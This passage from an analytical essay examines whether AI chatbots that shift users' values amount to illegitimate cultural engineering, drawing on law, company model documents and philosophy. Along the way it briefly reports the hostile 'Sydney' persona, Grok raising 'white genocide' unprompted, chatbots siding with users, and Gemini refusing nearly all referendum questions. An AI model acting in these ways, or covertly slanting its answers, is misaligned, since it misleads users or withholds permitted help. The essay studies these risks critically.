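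The order is much narrower than the Chinese measures because it does not apply to what companies sell to the public. A general law demanding neutrality would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since courts have often treated choices about what to publish as protected speech. Even so, the order could affect the chatbots the public uses, because a company may not want to train a separate model for the government. What neutrality requires is also unclear. Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as his example of an ideological dogma and named none from the right, so a cautious developer has more reason to worry about complaints of left-wing bias. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model, and disclosure is easier to check than neutrality.

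### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The values of the most widely used chatbots depend more directly on documents their makers wrote. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to help people reason well by their own standards. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. By default, Claude should be as reticent as a judge or civil servant about its opinions on contested moral and political questions, but it should state plainly what the evidence has settled. Businesses that build on Claude can change this default, for example to make it argue one side in a debating exercise.

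Anthropic also addresses influence on society as a whole. It notes that Claude talks to a huge number of people and that every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training), so their mistakes compound. It wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Its rule of thumb for manipulation is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This applies the publicity test to a single conversation. It works less well for influence that Claude does not recognise and so could not disclose.

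OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on what a model should do when it expects people to change their minds. It may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, nor privately decide "what future society should choose". That rules out a well-meant kind of cultural engineering, in which a system steers people towards values it expects them to approve of later.

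OpenAI treats neutrality as a matter of objectivity, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes as a default that only an explicit instruction can change, so that any slant stays visible. OpenAI also pledges never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions it gives ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reports that the October version of the Model Spec left such "red-line" commitments unchanged. They include a promise, already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The pledge on system messages would not cover a slant that came from training, where most default values originate. For training, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time users spend without benefit.

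To get the behaviour they want, Anthropic relies more on character and explains its reasons to Claude at length, while OpenAI relies more on rules and an order of priority among instructions. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this contrast. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages on loving humanity and being curious, which it had classed as style guidance, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now follow users' preferences more closely.

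OpenAI says it does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it acknowledges that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgments. Those judgments apply to a billion users. Dozens of employees have written parts of its Model Spec, and anyone on staff can propose changes. The company also collects public comments, but its staff approve the final text.

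Both documents mostly cover what a model does within a conversation. A model could follow them closely while its users' values drifted, as users' values briefly did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment with neutral chatbots. A developer would notice this drift only by comparing many users over time.

### Who can enforce the rules

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | States and individuals | Criminal courts, and the International Court of Justice in disputes between states |
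| *Meyer v. Nebraska* | American states and their schools | People whose rights a law infringes, by suing |
| Covenant, Articles 18 and 27 | States that have ratified it | The UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings are not binding, and some national courts |
| Declaration on Indigenous peoples, Article 8 | Nobody directly | National courts, where a country has written it into law |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | National regulators, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
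| China's interim measures | Public AI services in mainland China | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, which can suspend a service |
| US order on neutrality | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | The agency that bought the system, under its contract |
| Company documents | The company, by its own choice | Mainly the company |

The covenant's weakness matters most for ongoing campaigns. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the Human Rights Committee cannot review China's ethnic unity law. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the committee.

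Users have little power to enforce the companies' documents. Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and OpenAI its Spec whenever they like, and both warn that their models fall short of these documents. Anthropic says on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals, and it promises to be open about the differences. OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Spec.

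A published promise has some legal force in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers. A case would be weak if the model were only less even-handed than its maker hoped, because the maker had warned that this might happen. If a company pledged objectivity and secretly trained its model to favour a party or a religion, the case would be much stronger. An investigator would need internal records or a whistleblower to prove that the slant was deliberate, since an accidental one can produce the same answers.

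## Applying the tests to AI influence

A company's chatbot could slowly change what users care about without the company breaking any law or published promise. The seven questions can help judge whether such a change would be legitimate, but they suit ministries and schools better than companies.

### The seven questions put to chatbots

*Did those affected have a say?* Adults decide whether to use a chatbot, which is more choice than a Cree child had about residential school, but the company's staff decide its default values. Most of OpenAI's billion or so weekly users must live outside the United States and cannot vote for the government with the most power over the company. People who never use a chatbot have no say at all, even if their friends' advice comes from one.

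*Was refusal punished?* Nobody fines people for ignoring a chatbot, which is the clearest difference from the condemned campaigns. But refusal could become harder. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect that people who avoid AI will lose touch with others as it mediates more of culture. Some parts of culture may become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with courts. The Occitan-speaking mother who raised her children in French was in a similar position. This kind of pressure makes widespread use weaker evidence of approval, even though it isn't punishment.

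*Was the aim declared?* Anthropic and OpenAI have published long accounts of the values they want their models to show. But an unintended shift has no aim to declare, and its direction is hard to discover. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and all of them came out left of centre. He then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Most agreed more with centrist parties than with the left, so the questionnaire alone would have been a poor guide to their votes.

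*Were children removed from their parents' influence?* A child who uses a chatbot still lives at home, but her parents can't check months of private conversation as easily as a schoolbook, and they may be asking the same chatbot how to raise her. Parents can offset outside influence at home, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, only if their own values have stayed the same.

*Was the old practice banned, or a new one added?* Chatbots don't ban old practices, but what they add can crowd them out. In his lecture *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) points out that Indonesian has about 200 million speakers but too little online text to contribute much to a language model. A model asked how Indonesians see the world may therefore answer based on how Americans imagine they see it. A Kashmiri colleague of his noticed that ChatGPT wrote good story openings set in London or Paris but gave Srinagar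 the generic details of any poor country, an error that an emigrant's grandchild might miss.

*Did one group act on another, or a people on itself?* For most of the world, AI influence comes from outsiders, namely the staff of a few companies and the people who wrote the early web. Zuckerman found that his own blog had supplied about 400,000 tokens, or pieces of words, to a widely used collection of training text. Bloggers did not set out to change anyone in Jakarta, whereas the Canadian government did set out to change the Cree. For Americans, the influence is closer to a people acting on itself.

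*Could it be stopped or reversed?* A user can quit at any time, and a developer can retrain a model in months, but quitting does not undo a change in the surrounding culture. Suppose 80% of a woman's friends use chatbots that have shifted their values by 0.2 standard deviations. If she and the other non-users shift half as far as the average of the people around them, her values will shift by about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly half as far as the users' values.

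Chatbots do not use punishment, bans or the removal of children, the features most closely associated with condemned campaigns of cultural engineering. They do worse on the tests of whether people have a say in the change and whether a society can reverse it.

### Arguments that unforced influence can be wrong

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could spread harmful ideas and practices even if no one forces or intends it. They treat ideas and practices as competitors for people's attention and loyalty. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, so an idea could spread because models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

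Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became available for training later models. A few lines of prompting then made an unrelated model from Meta behave in much the same way.

Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading. The old protection was also weak, since Nazi anti-Semitism spread widely when humans filled every role. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this protection was imperfect, and say they are not judging whether societies are just. Their argument gives reason to worry that people could lose the ability to steer their culture, but it does not show that anyone has acted wrongly.

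Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering, but experience a change in their values only as wanting different things. If so, complaints, boycotts and elections would fail to correct the change. This is the problem of later approval again. Taken alone, though, the argument would let anyone who dislikes a cultural change call it capture and treat the contentment of the people affected as a symptom. A claim of capture needs independent evidence, such as what people choose when a lost option returns.

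*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice is made in some setting. Koralus replies that an unplanned setting is not a design. Many old cities grew without a planner, and it would be odd to describe the Amazon rainforest as garden architecture.

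If people made most of their decisions with AI, whoever controlled it could nudge them in every part of life. Koralus thinks this could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". People can argue about a warning label on a fizzy drink because they all see the same one, but they would have no common experience to discuss if each person's assistant framed the choice differently. He also argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, and that societies adapt because many people try different things. An assistant with a fixed model of good choices would give people fewer chances to do either.

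Koralus also cites an analysis that, after correcting for unpublished results, found no evidence that nudges work. If that is right, a world full of nudges would be less frightening. But chatbots also give reasons and suggest sentences, and experiments have shown that these can shift attitudes. The word "totalitarianism" fits badly where several companies compete and people can leave, but better where one authority controls an assistant that everyone has to use.

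Zuckerman draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar unrest in Italy ended in fascism. He concluded that schools, newspapers and the church made the existing order seem like common sense, even to people it disadvantaged, and he called this hegemony. Zuckerman thinks language models automate it, because they absorb the assumptions of the mostly Western, educated and rich people who wrote the web, and their output then becomes training text for later models.

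Zuckerman cites Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as evidence that these values are hard to change. When Musk disliked its answers, staff rewrote its standing instructions, sometimes clumsily. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods had failed, but he assumes that xAI tried them. Anthropic reduced Claude's habit of siding with users, apparently in part through retraining, so at least some defaults can change.

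The charge of hegemony is also serious only if the existing order is unjust, or if people have lost the ability to imagine a different one. Someone who thinks the web's common sense is mostly right may regard its spread as education. Zuckerman admits that the models' values are closer to his own than to Musk's and objects anyway, so his argument is more than a partisan complaint.

### The comparison with print and markets

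In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare these models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others had gathered. They consider it a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Companies have since used such models as agents for long tasks, but the comparison still describes much of what happens when people ask for advice.

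The history of earlier technologies is somewhat reassuring. People feared that they too would spread falsehoods or make everyone alike, and the results were mixed. The sociologist Max Weber worried that markets and bureaucracy would deaden and standardise life, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues leave open which view will fit AI better.

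They do not promise a good outcome, though. They credit print with a part in the French Revolution, and stress that editors, libel laws and peer review took long, deliberate effort to develop. Chatbots reached a billion people within four years, which leaves much less time for such effort. A small staff can also adjust the defaults of a model used by millions, whereas no single office sets all the prices in a market. In that respect a model is more like a bureaucracy, the kind of institution that ran the assimilation campaigns in Canada and Norway.

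Go offers a more hopeful example. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and developed others that differed from both its moves and earlier human play. But Go players could test new moves by seeing whether they helped win games, and there is no comparable test for new values.

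### The danger of holding people still

Responding to these worries by building systems that leave everyone's values as they are could block legitimate change, which Ammann argues can itself be a wrong. She extends Mill's argument for free speech to support this. People have often been mistaken about what is right, so some of today's moral convictions are probably mistaken too, and people need the freedom to revise them.

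She also describes how a system could take that freedom away without persuading anyone, using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. People tend to notice what they already care about. If a school expresses its aims as grades, pupils and teachers concentrate on what grades measure and pay less attention to curiosity. They then become less likely to notice what the grades leave out. Similarly, a recruiter may meet an unusual applicant and realise that the firm's criteria were too narrow, but software that strictly applies those criteria will reject the applicant. A cap on influence has a related drawback, because it would treat such a discovery as undesirable.

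Barmettler's referendums suggest that a model can be biased against change even when nobody seems to have intended it. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so ordinary political bias doesn't explain its votes. A country that followed Grok's advice would hardly have changed a law in five years. However, the models had to answer in one word after reading a short summary, and none besides these two leaned significantly towards yes or no.

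Refusing to answer is not neutral either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 98% of the same questions in German, which would leave an undecided voter to anyone else trying to persuade her. Agreeing with users entrenches their views, and giving every position equal space makes fringe positions look more respectable. Koralus proposes an assistant that asks Socratic questions instead of steering people towards answers. That would probably be better than a hidden recommendation, but even the neutral chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment briefly shifted people's values.

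Every setting has some influence, so legitimacy can't require having none. Settings can differ in who chose them, whether others can examine them, and how easily people can change them.

### Three invented deployments

**A compulsory school tutor.** A government requires every pupil to spend an hour a day with an AI tutor. The tutor teaches reading and arithmetic, and encourages values that the ministry has chosen and parliament has debated, such as hard work and national pride.

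Some government plans resemble parts of this. xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, as a tutor that follows the curriculum. China's education ministry wants all primary and secondary schools to have basic access to AI by 2030, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*. iChongqing reports that Chinese ministries have also called for using large models in moral education.

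Most people accept that schools teach some values, and an open, elected parliament is a reasonable body to choose them. But a software tutor could affect minorities in ways a textbook can't. Norwegian teachers could keep using Sámi in class despite their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocratic states have depended on officials who might refuse an order. A software tutor could have stopped using Sámi in every classroom on the same day. It could also have recorded what each child said about her family and adjusted its lessons accordingly.

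**Four rival chatbots.** In another country, adults choose freely among four companies' chatbots. All four give slightly more weight to careers than most people there do, although nobody intended this. Users can switch, but every alternative gives careers the same extra weight.

In Barmettler's questionnaire, average agreement among leading models from 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians in the same Swiss party. Whether a model came from China or the West did not predict its position.

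At first no company is clearly to blame, because none could easily have known. Once someone measures the tilt and publishes the result, companies can foresee that it will continue, so it becomes cultural engineering in the neutral sense used here. Correcting it would also be a choice about values, because someone would have to decide how much weight a career deserves.

Speakers of a declining minority language build an assistant that answers in it, using recordings and texts they have agreed to share. The assistant is open to anyone, and using it is voluntary.

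Zuckerman describes a project in New Zealand, whose government had suppressed the Māori language for decades. The broadcaster Te Hiku Media explained machine learning to Māori elders and won the community's consent. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of speech, and a contest between canoe-racing teams helped the effort. The resulting transcription system is 92% accurate, and learners can check their pronunciation against recordings of elders.

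Such an assistant could still express the majority's values in the minority's language if its makers built it on a general model. It could also favour the elders' views over those of younger speakers. The community therefore has reason to test the assistant and let members disagree about it, but these risks do not make it resemble forced assimilation.

| Question | School tutor | Four chatbots | Minority's assistant |
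|---|---|---|---|
| Did those affected have a say? | Voters did, though a minority may always lose | Over which to use, not over the tilt | Yes, if the whole community can take part |
| Was refusal punished? | Yes, if the state enforces attendance | No | No |
| Was the aim declared? | Yes | There was none | Yes |
| Were children removed? | No | No | No |
| Was the old practice banned, or a new one added? | Depends on what the tutor replaces | Added | An old practice gained a new use |
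| Did one group act on another? | Yes, if it targets a minority's identity | Partly, since developers set the defaults | A people on itself |
| Could it be stopped or reversed? | By parliament, but not by one family | By the developers, but not by switching | Yes |

### Firm and disputed verdicts

The minority's assistant is acceptable on nearly every view. It preserves an option that Elster and Raz would want people to have, and Kymlicka would defend the community's right to build it. A strict neutralist might object to public funding for it, but not to the assistant itself.

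It is equally clear that a compulsory tutor would be illegitimate if the government used it to replace a minority's language or identity. That would repeat Norway's old policy, with a tutor that followed instructions more reliably than human teachers did. Secretly giving the tutor a second set of values would also be wrong, whichever children it taught.

If the tutor's values are public and widely shared, the verdict depends more on which philosophical view one holds. Raz could approve if the values were good and left children able to choose their own lives. Someone who stresses self-direction would want older pupils to be able to question the tutor and families to have an alternative. Kymlicka would mainly ask whether the tutor imposed the majority's identity on others.

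Philosophers would disagree most about the four chatbots. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation does not cover this case, because nobody intends a hidden influence. Graff could still fault the companies if they knew that the tilt put people's autonomy at risk and could have removed the tilt. Ammann's account leaves the case as unclear as Finley's discovery of jazz. On most of these views, however, it would be wrong for the companies to hide the tilt if they learned of it.

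### Remedies

Disclosure helps least when it is vague. Koralus compares a notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" to the cookie banners that people click away. Even specific warnings failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiment. But if a company publishes its instructions, its training aims and the biases it has measured, researchers and rivals can check them. Disclosure is therefore more useful for holding companies to account than for protecting users during a conversation.

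Measuring drift would give companies something specific to disclose. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture with four parts: who creates it, who selects it, how much people take part in it together, and how diverse AI's output is. A sharp fall in any part within a year would trigger a review. If the threshold were five percentage points, a part that lost two points a year would fall 40 points in twenty years without triggering a review. A fixed minimum would eventually catch such a decline, and Sahoo proposes one for diversity. The index would still not show whether people cared less about their parents than before, so it could only supplement surveys of values.

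The result can also depend on the comparison group. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed tests in which language models seemed to agree more than independent systems should. Much of the excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. But when they studied only OpenAI's models, the similarity among them also disappeared, because any question the models all got wrong looked difficult. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Anyone measuring drift therefore needs a comparison group outside the one that may be drifting, and such a group becomes harder to find as more people use the same systems.

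Rival systems let people switch from a model they distrust. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and censorship, argues that even perfect information about a model's faults is little help without an alternative. But the four chatbots show that models from different companies can share an outlook. Variety probably requires different training text and different people in charge. *Gramsci's Nightmare* gives the example of Apertus, an open Swiss model whose training text is 40% non-English and includes Romansh and Swiss German. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that, in writing about climate change, specialised models could reduce the effects of models' answers becoming alike. But with too much specialisation, people who each consult a system built for their own group may have less in common to argue about.

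Giving the public a say is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses who chooses the default values. Sahoo wants permanent citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot and guaranteed places for minorities, to set binding requirements before companies release new kinds of cultural AI. Those requirements would come too late for chatbots a billion people already use, and the assemblies' 18-month cycle is slow when companies replace their models every few months.

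Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state decides what culture is acceptable, it gains power over how citizens understand the world, which weakens their ability to hold it to account. Assemblies would be safer if they mainly decided procedures, such as what companies must publish and whether parents can read a school tutor's conversations, and left values open to argument. Guaranteed places alone would not protect a minority, as the Sámi politician Isak Saba found in Norway's parliament. Sahoo's proposal to let communities opt out of requirements that conflict with their values would have helped him more.
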